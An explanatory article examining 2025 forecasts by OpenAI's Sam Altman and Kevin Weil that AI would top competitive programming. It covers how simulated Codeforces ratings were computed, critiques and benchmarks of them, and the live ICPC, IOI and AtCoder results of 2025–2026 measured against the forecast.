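# Forecasts by AI labs that AI would become the world's best competitive programmer

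## What OpenAI's leaders predicted in early 2025

On 3 February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience at the University of Tokyo that one of the company's AI models might become the best competitive programmer in the world by the end of the year. In competitive programming, people write programs against the clock to solve precisely stated problems, and a computer grades each program on tests that the contestants cannot see. Six weeks later Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made a stronger version of the same forecast. Both men supported it with a short series of world ranks for OpenAI's models, from about the millionth place to the 175th. Newsletters and business magazines repeated these ranks widely, but often reported the forecast as if it were about all programming rather than contests.

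### How programming contests work

In an invented example of a contest problem, the input is a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers, some of them negative, and the program has one second to print the largest total of any unbroken stretch of the list. The obvious program tries every stretch, but a list that long has about 20 billion of them, so the program runs out of time and fails even though its method is correct. A faster program uses the fact that the best stretch ending at a given number is either that number alone or that number added to the best stretch ending just before it. If a_i is the i-th number and b_i is the largest total of any stretch ending there, then b_i = max(a_i, a_i + b_{i−1}). The program can compute every b_i in one pass of about 200,000 steps, and the largest is the answer. Strong contestants would find this easy, since hard problems require several such observations,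 each of which becomes apparent only after the one before.

A contest made of problems like this is an algorithmic contest. Answers are exact, and a program either passes the tests or fails. In a heuristic contest, the organisers set one open-ended task, such as finding delivery routes that take a fleet of vans to a thousand addresses with as little driving as possible. Nobody knows the perfect answer, so the judges rank contestants by how good their solutions are. Much of the work is hours of trying ideas, measuring results and tuning. Someone who is very good at one kind of contest can be ordinary at the other.

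Four contests or contest sites come up again and again in claims about AI:

- Codeforces is a website that runs live contests all year round. It gives each contestant a rating, a number similar to a chess player's Elo rating, which summarizes how that person has placed against others.
- AtCoder is a Japanese site that holds its World Tour Finals in Tokyo every year, with a heuristic and an algorithmic division. An OpenAI system beat the human finalists in both divisions in 2026, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) recounts.
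- The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for secondary-school students, who compete alone. In 2024 they had ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).
- The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for teams of university students. Its 2025 World Finals consisted of twelve problems, The Decoder reported.

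AI companies like these contests because a computer can grade the solutions, which makes the problems convenient for both measuring and training models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries tasks, and training adjusts it toward the attempts that earn reward. For a contest problem, hidden tests can determine the reward. OpenAI used RL to build what it calls reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. It released the first, o1, in preview form in September 2024 and announced a much stronger one, o3, that December.

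### Altman's remarks in Tokyo

The event's host, the university's centre for global education, counted 36 students, in subjects from engineering to medicine to philosophy (UTokyo GlobE, 2025). They asked Altman and Weil about robotics, space engineering, the ethics of AI and how to start a business. The ranks came up in passing, to illustrate how quickly RL was improving the company's models. The University of Tokyo's *UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students* (2025) does not mention them.

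Altman said OpenAI's first reasoning model had been roughly the millionth best competitive programmer in the world, a later model had reached the top 10,000, and o3 was the 175th best. He said an unreleased internal model now stood at "around 50", and "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring new scientific knowledge* has the same wording for o3, the internal model and the forecast.

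The forecast was hedged, and it was also too vague to score without further assumptions. Altman attributed the figure of 50 to an "internal benchmark", which suggests a simulated result, in which the company runs a model on past problems and estimates where it would have placed. A live result, which a model earns during a contest on problems that are not yet public, is harder to dispute. Altman did not say which kind of result would count as "number one". He also did not name a contest, or say whether the winning model had to be available to customers or how much computing power it could use on each problem.

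OpenAI had hinted at something similar before. When it presented o3 in December 2024, it gave the model's Codeforces rating, 2727 at the most expensive setting, but no rank. The presenters compared the figure with their own ratings. The head of research said his best was about 2500 on a comparable site, and someone mentioned a colleague rated around 3000. In Coconote's automatic transcript, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a speaker jokes that the colleague has "a few more months" to enjoy it. The transcript does not identify speakers, but the blogger thezvi, in *o3, Oh My*, attributes the line to Altman and thought he was obviously not joking. The same post quotes an outside commentator who had already converted the rating into a rank, "#175".

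In Tokyo Altman also described the limits of what the ranks meant, but these remarks were less widely repeated. He said that models trained with RL do not get better at everything, and that the company can make them better "in certain dimensions". Contest programming fits that description because the reward is easy to compute. He said his latest model could program "unbelievably well" but was "not so good" at inventing totally new algorithms, new physics or new biology. He expected that ability to come with a further increase in scale of roughly a hundredfold. Contestants also devise algorithms, but unlike someone inventing a totally new one, they know that a solution exists and that the problem's author has found it, usually by combining known techniques in an unfamiliar way.

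Altman's other caveat was that OpenAI still had a lot of research to do before it could build a coding agent, a system that carries out a software job through many steps on its own. In the same session, he therefore placed OpenAI about fifty places from the top of competitive programming but considerably further from automating a programmer's ordinary work. His caveat is evidence against reading the first-place forecast as a forecast of automated software engineering.

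Altman was less careful elsewhere in the session. He told the students that they would not be better than AI at mathematics, programming or physics, and compared trying to be better to competing with a calculator at arithmetic, according to dev.ua's *Sam Altman told students that trying to beat AI is like trying...*. As reported, he did not limit the claim to competitive programming or cite a benchmark. He advised the students to learn what people want, adapt quickly and use the tools.

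### Weil's version: "forever"

Weil returned to the subject in March on *Overpowered*, a YouTube show hosted by Varun Mayya and Tanmay Bhat. Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* reports that Mayya asked for a realistic date for the full automation of functional code, citing a view from Anthropic, a rival AI company, that 99% of it would be automated by 2027. Weil replied that he would be surprised if it took until 2027. He said that writing good code takes reasoning, so better reasoning models would write better code, and he cited contest rankings as evidence.

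His forecast, which Business Today's *Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as...* (2025) quotes at length, was that 2025 would be the year in which AI became better than humans at competitive coding "forever". He restricted it: this would be so "at least by competitive coding benchmarks". It is still a bolder claim than Altman's. A contestant can be number one in December and number four in January, and Altman had said only "maybe". Weil was forecasting a change that would not reverse. He compared it with multiplication, where computers had passed people 70 years earlier, and with chess, where by his dating AI had done so 15 years earlier. (IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so he was being generous to the humans.)

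The comparison with multiplication and chess strongly supports "forever", because people have not caught up again once a machine has overtaken them at a task with fixed rules and a clear score. But both tasks are narrow, so the comparison is weak evidence for anything wider. A chess program can beat every living grandmaster and be useless for anything else. Weil said that AI passing humans at software mattered far more than at chess, because software can be used to create anything, but his evidence was still about contests. He also said that people would remain important for deciding which problems to solve and where to focus, and that they would increasingly manage "AI employees" who did much of the basic work.

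Both forecasts extrapolated from recent progress. Weil qualified his with the phrase "at the rate we're going." By Altman's figures, OpenAI's best rank had improved by a factor of 20,000 in the less than five months between the release of o1-preview and the Tokyo talk. A further factor of 50 would bring it to first place, with eleven months left. Jason Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, had made the general case in a December post that thezvi quotes. He wrote that the step from o1 to o3 had taken only three months, whereas the older method of training ever larger models on more text produced a new model every year or two.

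There were reasons to discount this arithmetic even then, because the early ranks are very rough. Altman put a model in the top 10,000, while Weil put o1 in the top 1,000, though Altman did not name the model he meant. The millionth place cannot be a Codeforces rank, since the site had about 168,000 users over six months, according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Weil explained the figure by comparing it with the 30 to 40 million programmers he estimated there are in the world, which put o1-preview in the top 2 or 3 percent. On Codeforces itself, the model had done better than 62 percent of contestants, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. Weil's percentage therefore depends on the plausible assumption that most people who never enter contests would do worse than most people who do. It also means that the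 series starts with a rank among all programmers and ends with a rank on Codeforces.

Progress was also slower than the announcements suggested. OpenAI announced o1-preview after safety testing but announced o3 before that testing had begun, so thezvi put the real gap between the two at four or five months. He added that much of o3's improvement came from test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. o3 had used more than $1,000 of it on some tasks, and a company cannot multiply that cost many more times. These points made the trend in rankings from a millionth to first a less reliable guide than it looked, though they did not make first place in 2025 unlikely.

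### Four claims that press reports merged

The coverage conflated four independent claims. One is that an AI is the best contestant, meaning it finishes ahead of every human in timed contests, which the standings can confirm or refute.

Being the best programmer is different from being the best competitive programmer, and no world ranking exists for it. Most of a programmer's work is reading other people's code, finding out what a customer needs, and keeping a system running for years while its requirements change.

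Whether coding is fully automated depends on how much code people still write themselves, not on whether a model is the world's best programmer. A merely competent model could write most of the code if it were cheap and reliable, while a model that wins contests might still leave most of the work to people if it couldn't reliably complete jobs that last a week. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was forecasting this kind of change that spring when he predicted what share of code AI would write, rather than how it would rank in contests.

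Whether programmers keep their jobs depends partly on how much more software people would order if it cost less. Weil expected AI to take over much of the basic work, but he did not expect it to replace people entirely.

The Rundown's *DeepMind's AI math genius*, a newsletter issue that covered the Tokyo talk, described OpenAI's internal model as the 50th-best programmer in the world. It omitted the word "competitive", so a contest ranking read as a ranking of programmers in general. Coverage of Weil's interview made similar changes. Outlook Business's headline said AI would surpass "human coders" by the end of the year, although the article's first sentence limited the claim to contest benchmarks. Business Today went further, with a headline saying coding would be automated sooner than 2027 and an opening line saying AI would surpass human coders forever by the end of the year. The article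 merged Weil's answer about automation and his forecast about contests into one claim with the contest forecast's deadline.

Remarks by Weil and Altman contributed to the journalists' interpretation. Weil limited his claim to competitive coding, but a sentence or two later he closed his comparison with chess by saying that this was the year AI got better than humans "at programming forever". In an interview that March with Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery, Altman made a remark about jobs that gave Davis the headline *Maybe We Do Need Less Software Engineers*. Altman said that when he left school, the obvious tactical choice was to get very good at coding, and that now it was to get very good at using AI tools.

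## What a ranking of 175th in the world measures

OpenAI estimated o3's rank among the world's competitive programmers from simulated contests rather than live ones. It had done the same for o1. When a Codeforces user asked for o1's account name, a member of OpenAI's reasoning team replied that the rating came from a simulation, a "best effort" to approximate a live performance.

At first OpenAI published very little about the method. In December 2024 another user, di_z, objected that nobody outside the company knew which problems o3 had solved or whether they were new. di_z suggested special accounts that would let AI models enter live rounds without affecting anyone else's rating. OpenAI gave a full account in February 2025, in an appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which lists o3's rating as 2724 rather than the announced 2727.

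### How OpenAI simulated the contests

The test consisted of twelve Codeforces contests from December 2023 to August 2024. All were in Division 1, the tier for stronger contestants, or open to both divisions. They took place after o3's training data ended, and OpenAI also searched that data for similar problems, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs. OpenAI ranked them with a scoring function it had trained to pick out promising programs, and the model could submit up to ten. OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any of the ten passed the full set of tests. This was slightly more generous than the rules for human contestants. They can also resubmit, but during the contest they see only the results of preliminary tests, and a program that passes those can still fail afterwards, when it is too late to fix. OpenAI considered the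 difference small because the preliminary tests in Division 1 are usually thorough.

The choice of which programs to submit mattered a great deal. On one problem rated 2200, only 57 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one 40% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first. On another problem, rated 2300, only six programs were correct, and o3 again succeeded with its first submission.

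Over all twelve contests, o3 solved 73 of 102 problems. The paper's counts of correct programs imply that submitting ten randomly chosen programs per problem would have solved about 62, and submitting one would have solved about 46. The rating of 2724 therefore describes o3 with a lot of test-time compute and a good way of choosing among its attempts. With only one program per problem, the same model would have been a noticeably weaker competitor.

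OpenAI then had to decide how fast the model had been, because Codeforces awards more points for quicker solutions and a model, unlike a person, can work on every problem at once. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI reduced this advantage by giving the model the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. The model's total score determined its place in each contest's standings. OpenAI then calculated which rating would make those twelve placings most likely, given the human contestants' ratings. It confirmed that the same calculation recovered the known ratings of human contestants.

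### What the rating predicts

If contestant A has the Codeforces rating R_A and contestant B has R_B, the estimated chance that A finishes ahead of B in a contest is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of beating the other. A lead of 400 points gives the higher-rated one odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten.

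Two weeks before Altman spoke in Tokyo, the contestant jiangly won a round that was predicted to raise his rating to 4038, the highest ever, according to *Congratulations* (warmingcium, 2025). That is 1,314 points above o3's rating of 2724, and the formula gives o3 about a 0.05% chance of finishing ahead of him. The top rating has fallen since. Benq led a Codeforces leaderboard from spring 2026 with 3792, and a contestant rated 2724 would have about a 0.2% chance of finishing ahead of Benq. These figures are rough, since they stretch the formula to very lopsided pairings. Finishing first would also require beating everyone else.

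OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* says that o3 would be among the top 200 active participants, but that the very best people "remain much stronger". They solve more than 85% of problems, while o3 had solved 72%.

### Why ranks make a poor trend line

The ranks Altman gave improved from millionth to 50th by factors of 100, 57 and then 3.5, and reaching first place required another factor of 50. By rank, progress had nearly stalled just before a very large final step, but OpenAI's ratings give a different impression.

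| System | Codeforces rating | Share of contestants below it | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% | |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% | 450 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% | 415 |
| o1-ioi | 2214 | 98% | 541 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% | 510 |

The gains are all of similar size, but they took the models past very different numbers of people. A gain of 450 points took o1-preview past half of all contestants, and a gain of 510 took o3 past fewer than 2% of them, because few people have ratings that high. The gaps between neighbouring ranks are widest at the top. First and tenth place on the spring 2026 leaderboard were 416 points apart, about the same as the gap between o1-preview and o1.

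The first-place forecast looks less reckless in rating points than in ranks. o3 was 1,466 points above o1-preview, which OpenAI had released only that September, and needed another 1,314 to reach jiangly. Another year of progress at a similar pace would have closed that gap.

Part of that pace, though, came from a kind of gain that a company can repeat only a limited number of times. o1-ioi was a version of o1 with extra training on programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing among thousands of attempts. With the extra training alone, its rating was 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the problem's public tests raised it to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214. Filtering and choosing among attempts therefore accounted for about 400 of the 541 points it gained. This helps only when at least one attempt is correct, and on 23 of the 29 problems that o3 failed, none of its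 1,162 programs was correct.

OpenAI published no rating, list of contests or method for the internal model that Altman placed "around 50". That ranking may not have come from the same simulation, with the same allowances, as the ranking of 175th. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement from 175th to around 50th came from a better model and how much from more attempts.

### Did o3 earn its rating by being fast?

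The day after OpenAI announced o3, the Codeforces user raoxj (2024) argued in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that a model might reach a rating of 2727 without being able to solve problems rated anywhere near 2700. Problems lose points as a contest goes on. A person usually solves a problem at the limit of their ability in the second half, when it is worth less than 60% of its original points. A model that can solve a problem may do so within a minute and earn nearly all the points, so it can match a strong person's total by solving fewer and easier problems.

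In Codeforces Round 990, for example, the contestant whose performance was closest to 2727 scored 2,492 points. A model that solved the first two problems immediately, without a failed attempt, would have needed only an 82.8% chance of doing the same on the third to match that score on average. The second problem was rated 1600 and the third 2100. After similar calculations for eight rounds, raoxj estimated that the reasoning skill behind o3's rating was about 2200 to 2300, which raoxj still called "extremely impressive". raoxj compared the situation to exhibition matches in the video game StarCraft 2, where a cap on the AI's actions per minute kept it from winning on speed alone.

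The February paper resolves most of this worry, which was reasonable given what OpenAI had published by then. Under the median rule, o3 received no bonus for answering in the first minute. OpenAI's researchers noted that, with enough hardware, the model's real solving times would have produced a rating above 2724.

The results for individual problems are even better evidence. Across the twelve contests, o3 solved eight of the eleven problems rated from 2700 to 2900 and three of the 24 rated 3000 or higher, including one rated 3400. raoxj had assumed that a model would solve problems in order of difficulty and then stop, but o3 was much more erratic. In Round 934 it failed a problem rated 2000, for which one program in 1,162 was right, and solved one rated 2800.

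OpenAI's median rule addresses only part of the objection. It corrects the points for each solved problem, but it does not correct for extra time or make the model choose between problems. A person who spends an hour on one hard problem has an hour less for the others, while o3 could work on all of them for as long as it needed. A commenter on raoxj's post guessed that an average master-level contestant, rated several hundred points below o3, would also perform at 2700 if given a week for a three-hour contest.

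### A harsher test: LiveCodeBench Pro

In June 2025 a group that included olympiad medallists published a much less favourable measurement, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). They collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests, capturing each one before solutions or discussions appeared online. They rated difficulty on the Codeforces scale, on which a contestant rated 2500 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2500. Problems rated up to 2000 counted as easy, those above 3000 as hard, and the rest as medium.

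Each model had one attempt per problem and could not run its code first. All of them scored 0% on the hard problems. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high-effort setting, solved 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones, which gave it a rating of 2116. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini.

Most of that 600-point gap seems to come from the test conditions. When Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini, at its medium setting, ten attempts instead of one, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They conjectured that the remaining 400 points or so came largely from tools, such as a terminal where the model can test a program before submitting it. Its score on the hard problems stayed at zero even with more attempts.

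The group's 0% does not directly contradict OpenAI's results, because the group did not test o3. OpenAI's twelve contests had 22 problems rated above 3000, and o3 solved three. But only about one in 80 of the programs it wrote for those 22 problems was correct, so with a single attempt at each, it would most likely have solved none. Both results are plausible, but they measure different things. A single attempt without tools is closer to measuring what a model can work out in one go. Contest entrants may test and resubmit their programs, so OpenAI's conditions are fairer for a claim about contest rank.

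Zheng and colleagues also found that the models' abilities varied more across topics than people's did. o4-mini performed above the level of grandmaster, one of the site's highest titles, in combinatorics and a few other areas where known techniques help a lot. Most models were rated below 1500 on problems that depend on spotting one unexpected fact. The group also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in algorithmic logic and 25 fewer in carrying out an idea. Because a single rating averages over these differences, it is a less informative measure of a model's ability than of a person's.

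o4-mini's rating fell to about 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the grader. OpenAI left one contest out of its own test because it contained an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade. The omission probably raised o3's rating, although one contest out of thirteen cannot have changed it much.

Scores on the benchmark have risen much higher since then. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured 83.8% for GLM 5.2 and 78.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, with one attempt per problem. They did not break the scores down by difficulty, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives results only for easy and medium problems, so progress on hard problems is difficult to track.

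Indirect evidence suggests that the 0% is out of date. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page lists a rating of 2887 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which corresponds to roughly a one-in-three chance of solving a problem rated 3000. Newer models have since solved some easier tests completely. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100% on the olympiad problems in Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) benchmark.

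### AI use by human contestants

A Codeforces rating measures a contestant only against other contestants, some of whom now use AI without declaring it. Yao (2026) explains in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that the site has no supervision and no enforced limit on AI assistance. In a post on the site, the user DNR reported that AI had solved at least seven problems in a recent Division 1 round, enough for anyone who quickly passed the problem statements to GPT to finish fourth or better. DNR added that people using AI had placed above tourist, one of the strongest contestants in the site's history, in the two latest Division 1 rounds, and concluded that "ratings don't have much value any more". One commenter guessed that more than a fifth of the top 100 in such rounds were cheating, even after the site had removed the accounts it caught.

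These are impressions from frustrated contestants, and more systematic evidence is indirect. Yao followed the practice records of 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025, looking for signs of AI help: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick rounds of debugging. Users who joined later showed more of this pattern. But the change did not closely coincide with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and Yao could not observe AI use directly.

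Undeclared AI use can lower the ratings of honest contestants, who lose points when someone secretly using AI finishes ahead of them. This may partly explain why jiangly's rating fell from a predicted 4038 in January 2025 to 3631 on the spring 2026 leaderboard, though top ratings also swing a lot from one round to the next. A simulated rating computed against 2026 contestants is not directly comparable with o3's 2724, which OpenAI computed against contestants from 2023 and 2024. The finals of the ICPC and the IOI offer a cleaner human standard because contestants compete in person, under supervision and without AI.

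## Contest results of 2025 and 2026 compared with the forecast

Altman never defined "number one", so whether OpenAI reached it by 31 December 2025 depends on the standard used. It could mean holding the top rating, winning one live contest, or winning several to rule out luck. The opponents also matter, because some of the most famous contests admit only students, and a model can win one of those without facing the world's strongest programmers.

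The most natural reading of the forecast is that an OpenAI model would beat the world's best contestants in a live contest before the end of 2025. OpenAI came close that year and succeeded in July 2026.

### Results before the deadline

In July 2025 OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, where it and twelve human finalists had ten hours to work on a single optimization problem. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked on its own and under the same rules as the finalists. OpenAI, which also sponsored the contest, did not disclose which model it was. The model led for most of the day but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* (2025) gives the final scores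 as about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%.

Second place in that field was impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well AI performs in algorithmic contests, the kind Altman's rankings were based on. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in AtCoder's algorithmic division.

At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students on problems with exact solutions, OpenAI's system scored higher than all but five of the 330 human contestants. OpenAI had placed in the 49th percentile a year earlier.

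The ICPC World Finals followed on 4 September, with 139 university teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025). OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems within the five-hour limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that an official ICPC judge evaluated its programs alongside the students' entries. GPT-5, which was already on sale, solved eleven problems, and an unreleased experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that the system could run its code but had no internet access. The winning human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven, according to *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep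 Think solved ten, which Google DeepMind (2025) calculated would have put it second among the university teams.

This result is the best evidence that the forecast came true on time. It was achieved live, the judge was independent of OpenAI, and no human team matched the score. But OpenAI's opponents were all students, since contestants who left university years ago, such as tourist, cannot enter. The three members of each team also have to share one computer, which slows them down when several have a solution ready to type.

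Before the deadline, an AI won a live contest open to everyone, but it was not OpenAI's. On 14 December 2025, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI finished first among more than 800 entrants in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. Entrants had four hours to plan production with machines that make apples and machines that make those machines. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* explains that the agent wrote many programs in parallel, summarized what it had learned from their scores, and used the summary to write the next batch. It made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at a total cost of about $1,300.

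The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had expected language models to struggle with it. After reading the logs, he still thought people were better at the careful analysis he had in mind, but that the agent had made up for this with more trial and error than any person could manage. Although the agent won this contest, its rating over all its contests was 2592, which placed it 66th among the site's active users. A forecast that an AI would win a contest could therefore have been right in the same week that a forecast that it would hold the top rating was wrong.

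The other near miss was the Meta Hacker Cup, an annual contest run by the owner of Facebook, which had separate tracks for people and AI in 2025. According to *Thanks to Tourist for defending Humans (probably for the last time!)*, a Codeforces post by deepswirl (2025), tourist won the human track with 71 points and the best AI entry scored 70. If those scores are right, the AI entry finished one point behind tourist. It was not OpenAI's system, and deepswirl believed that one researcher had built it on a small budget.

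### From a high rating to live wins

Early in 2026 Google reported a Codeforces rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, more than 700 points above o3's. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) equates this with eighth place in the world and notes that Google tested the model on past problems. Under the rating formula, a contestant rated 3455 would have about a 13% chance of finishing ahead of Benq, the leader that spring. So this model had not reached the top even after the forecast's deadline, and even with the advantages of a simulated result.

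In March 2026, Li and colleagues at the company DeepReinforce entered their system, GrandCode, in three live Codeforces rounds within nine days, and it came first in all three. GrandCode combines several models that propose conjectures about a problem, write solutions and invent test cases meant to make those solutions fail. On hard problems, it also continues training during the contest.

Two of those rounds were in Division 2, which is for lower-rated contestants. Only Round 1088, on 28 March, was a combined round that officially included the top tier. GrandCode finished all of that round's problems in 1 hour 41 minutes, within the limit of two and a half hours.

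The way the team submitted its programs also makes the result less convincing. Codeforces restricts AI-generated work and may remove accounts that it suspects of using AI, and high-placed accounts attract more scrutiny. The team used a different account for the final standings in each round. It sent in individual solutions separately as they became ready, then submitted the full set from the account that counted when the human contestants had nearly finished. Because of the delay, GrandCode received 15,008 points in Round 1088 instead of the 16,511 it would have earned by submitting each solution there on completion. But the separate submissions let it learn from the judge without collecting penalties on the account that counted, an advantage no honest contestant has. Li and colleagues argue that the missing penalties were small, since no problem took more than four attempts. They are probably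 right about the points, but this was only one win over a full-strength field, in a contest whose organisers had not agreed to an AI entry.

### The AtCoder finals of July 2026

AtCoder agreed to a "Human vs. AI" exhibition match against an OpenAI agent and announced it as part of the 2026 World Tour Finals. It offered a Humanity Prevails Award of 600,000 yen, on top of the first prize of one million yen, to a finalist who won the contest and beat the AI.

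The heuristic division came first. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants had two days to work on one problem, with at least five minutes between submissions and none accepted overnight. AtCoder based the final ranking on inputs it had not used for the provisional scores, so a program tuned too closely to the earlier inputs would have dropped in the ranking. OpenAI won by a wide margin, even though the organisers had chosen a problem they thought would favour people. Dębiak, who had beaten its model the year before, told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days of work to match OpenAI's score, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate.

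The algorithmic division, held the next day, was a better test of the first-place forecast because it resembled the contests behind the ranks Altman cited. Twelve finalists had seven hours to solve five problems. AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026) lists tourist as the top-ranked finalist, with a rating of 3797. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), the problems were worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, and each incorrect attempt added five minutes to a time penalty used only to break ties.

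OpenAI's system solved problems A, B and C quickly and then got stuck. Two hours into the contest, it had made several failed attempts at D and E, while no human had solved more than one problem. It solved D after about three hours and E some time later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Dębiak, who followed the contest on X, observed that the system did not fit the earlier pattern of being either quickly right or completely helpless. The system finished with all 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300 by solving A, B and D, and no human solved C or E. At the award ceremony, the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

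Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system on the livestream during the contest. It was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small amount of software around it to increase its test-time compute. It had no internet access. In tests on earlier AtCoder contests, it had usually solved every problem in under an hour. By Minaiev's account, D and E were well beyond anything his team had previously met on AtCoder.

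Minaiev also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. Six months before July 2026 was January, just after the deadline. If "most" means at least three of the five, the January system would have solved two at best. Any two of A, B and C are worth at most 2,400 points, well below the best human's 4,300, and a weaker system is unlikely to have solved D or E, which took the stronger one hours.

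This was an offhand remark about an unusually hard set of problems, from someone with an interest in showing rapid progress. The older system might have done better in an ordinary contest. Even so, the remark is the most direct evidence of how OpenAI would have fared against the best people at the end of 2025, and it suggests that the lack of a suitable contest was not the only reason the company had not won one. The forecast came true a little over six months late.

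### NVIDIA's run at the 2026 olympiad

A month after the result at AtCoder, another company's AI system outscored the top contestant at the IOI. Nearly 400 students competed in Tashkent from 9 to 15 August, and Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points out of 600, as Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports. The system, built by Ficek and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, scored 535.4 on the same problems. They ran it during the contest, before the problems were public, under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official results.

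The system depended on a loop the team calls GenCorrect. For each problem, the model first wrote up to 200 programs. Software discarded those that didn't compile, grouped the rest by similarity, and chose ten different ones so that the submissions would not repeat the same mistake. The judge returned a score for each part of the problem, since the IOI gives partial credit for solving easier versions. The model then received these scores and three of its earlier programs, chosen to preserve what already worked and help with what did not, and wrote another batch. Five rounds of ten submissions used up the 50 the rules allow. For the last round, the team increased the batch to 1,000 programs and ranked them by running them on tests the model had written.

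The GenCorrect loop mattered more than the model's ability to solve a problem in one attempt. On the 2025 IOI problems, the compressed version of the model that NVIDIA used in the live run earned 52.8% of the points with a single attempt per problem, well below the gold-medal threshold. An earlier version's score rose from 344 points after one round of GenCorrect to 502 after five.

NVIDIA's margin was also less secure than its single live score suggests. After the contest, the team ran the standard form of the loop five more times on the 2026 problems. The scores averaged 521.72, but the lowest was 495.0, which Xu would have beaten.

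### Were these fair contests?

People who object to such comparisons say that the AI entrants had resources no person has. NVIDIA's system could write about 1,800 programs per problem and used up to 760 of the company's GB300 processors at once. OpenAI has not said how much computing power it used at AtCoder. A human contestant gets tired and can follow only one or two ideas at a time. Submissions stopped during the overnight break in AtCoder's heuristic final, but a machine could in principle have kept working while its opponents slept. Ficek and colleagues accept part of the objection, describing their result as a comparison under the same time and submission limits rather than equal resources.

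Contest rules have never required entrants to have equal resources. They limit time, submissions and outside help, and the AI entrants at AtCoder and the ICPC kept to the same limits. Weil's comparison with chess applies well here. A chess program examines far more positions than a grandmaster does, but nobody thinks this makes the grandmaster the stronger player.

The reply is convincing on the question of who would finish first. The AtCoder scores also show that parallel work cannot be the whole explanation. No human solved C or E, so even if the twelve finalists had pooled every solution they found in seven hours, their total would have been 4,300 points, from A, B and D. Twelve people working separately are not the same as thousands of coordinated attempts, but more attempts do not help when none contains the right idea, as with the problems that o3 failed.

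The objection has more force against claims about ordinary users. If a win required a very expensive run, someone paying for the same model could not expect similar results. By November 2026 there was some evidence that ordinary users could expect them. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 网易, describes a test on a problem from a Division 1 Codeforces round held five days earlier. Of the 519 people in that round, only the winner had solved it, 110 minutes into the two-hour contest. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5, both without internet access. Claude Opus 5.5, which the testers had prevented from running code, returned a request to check its conjecture instead of a program.

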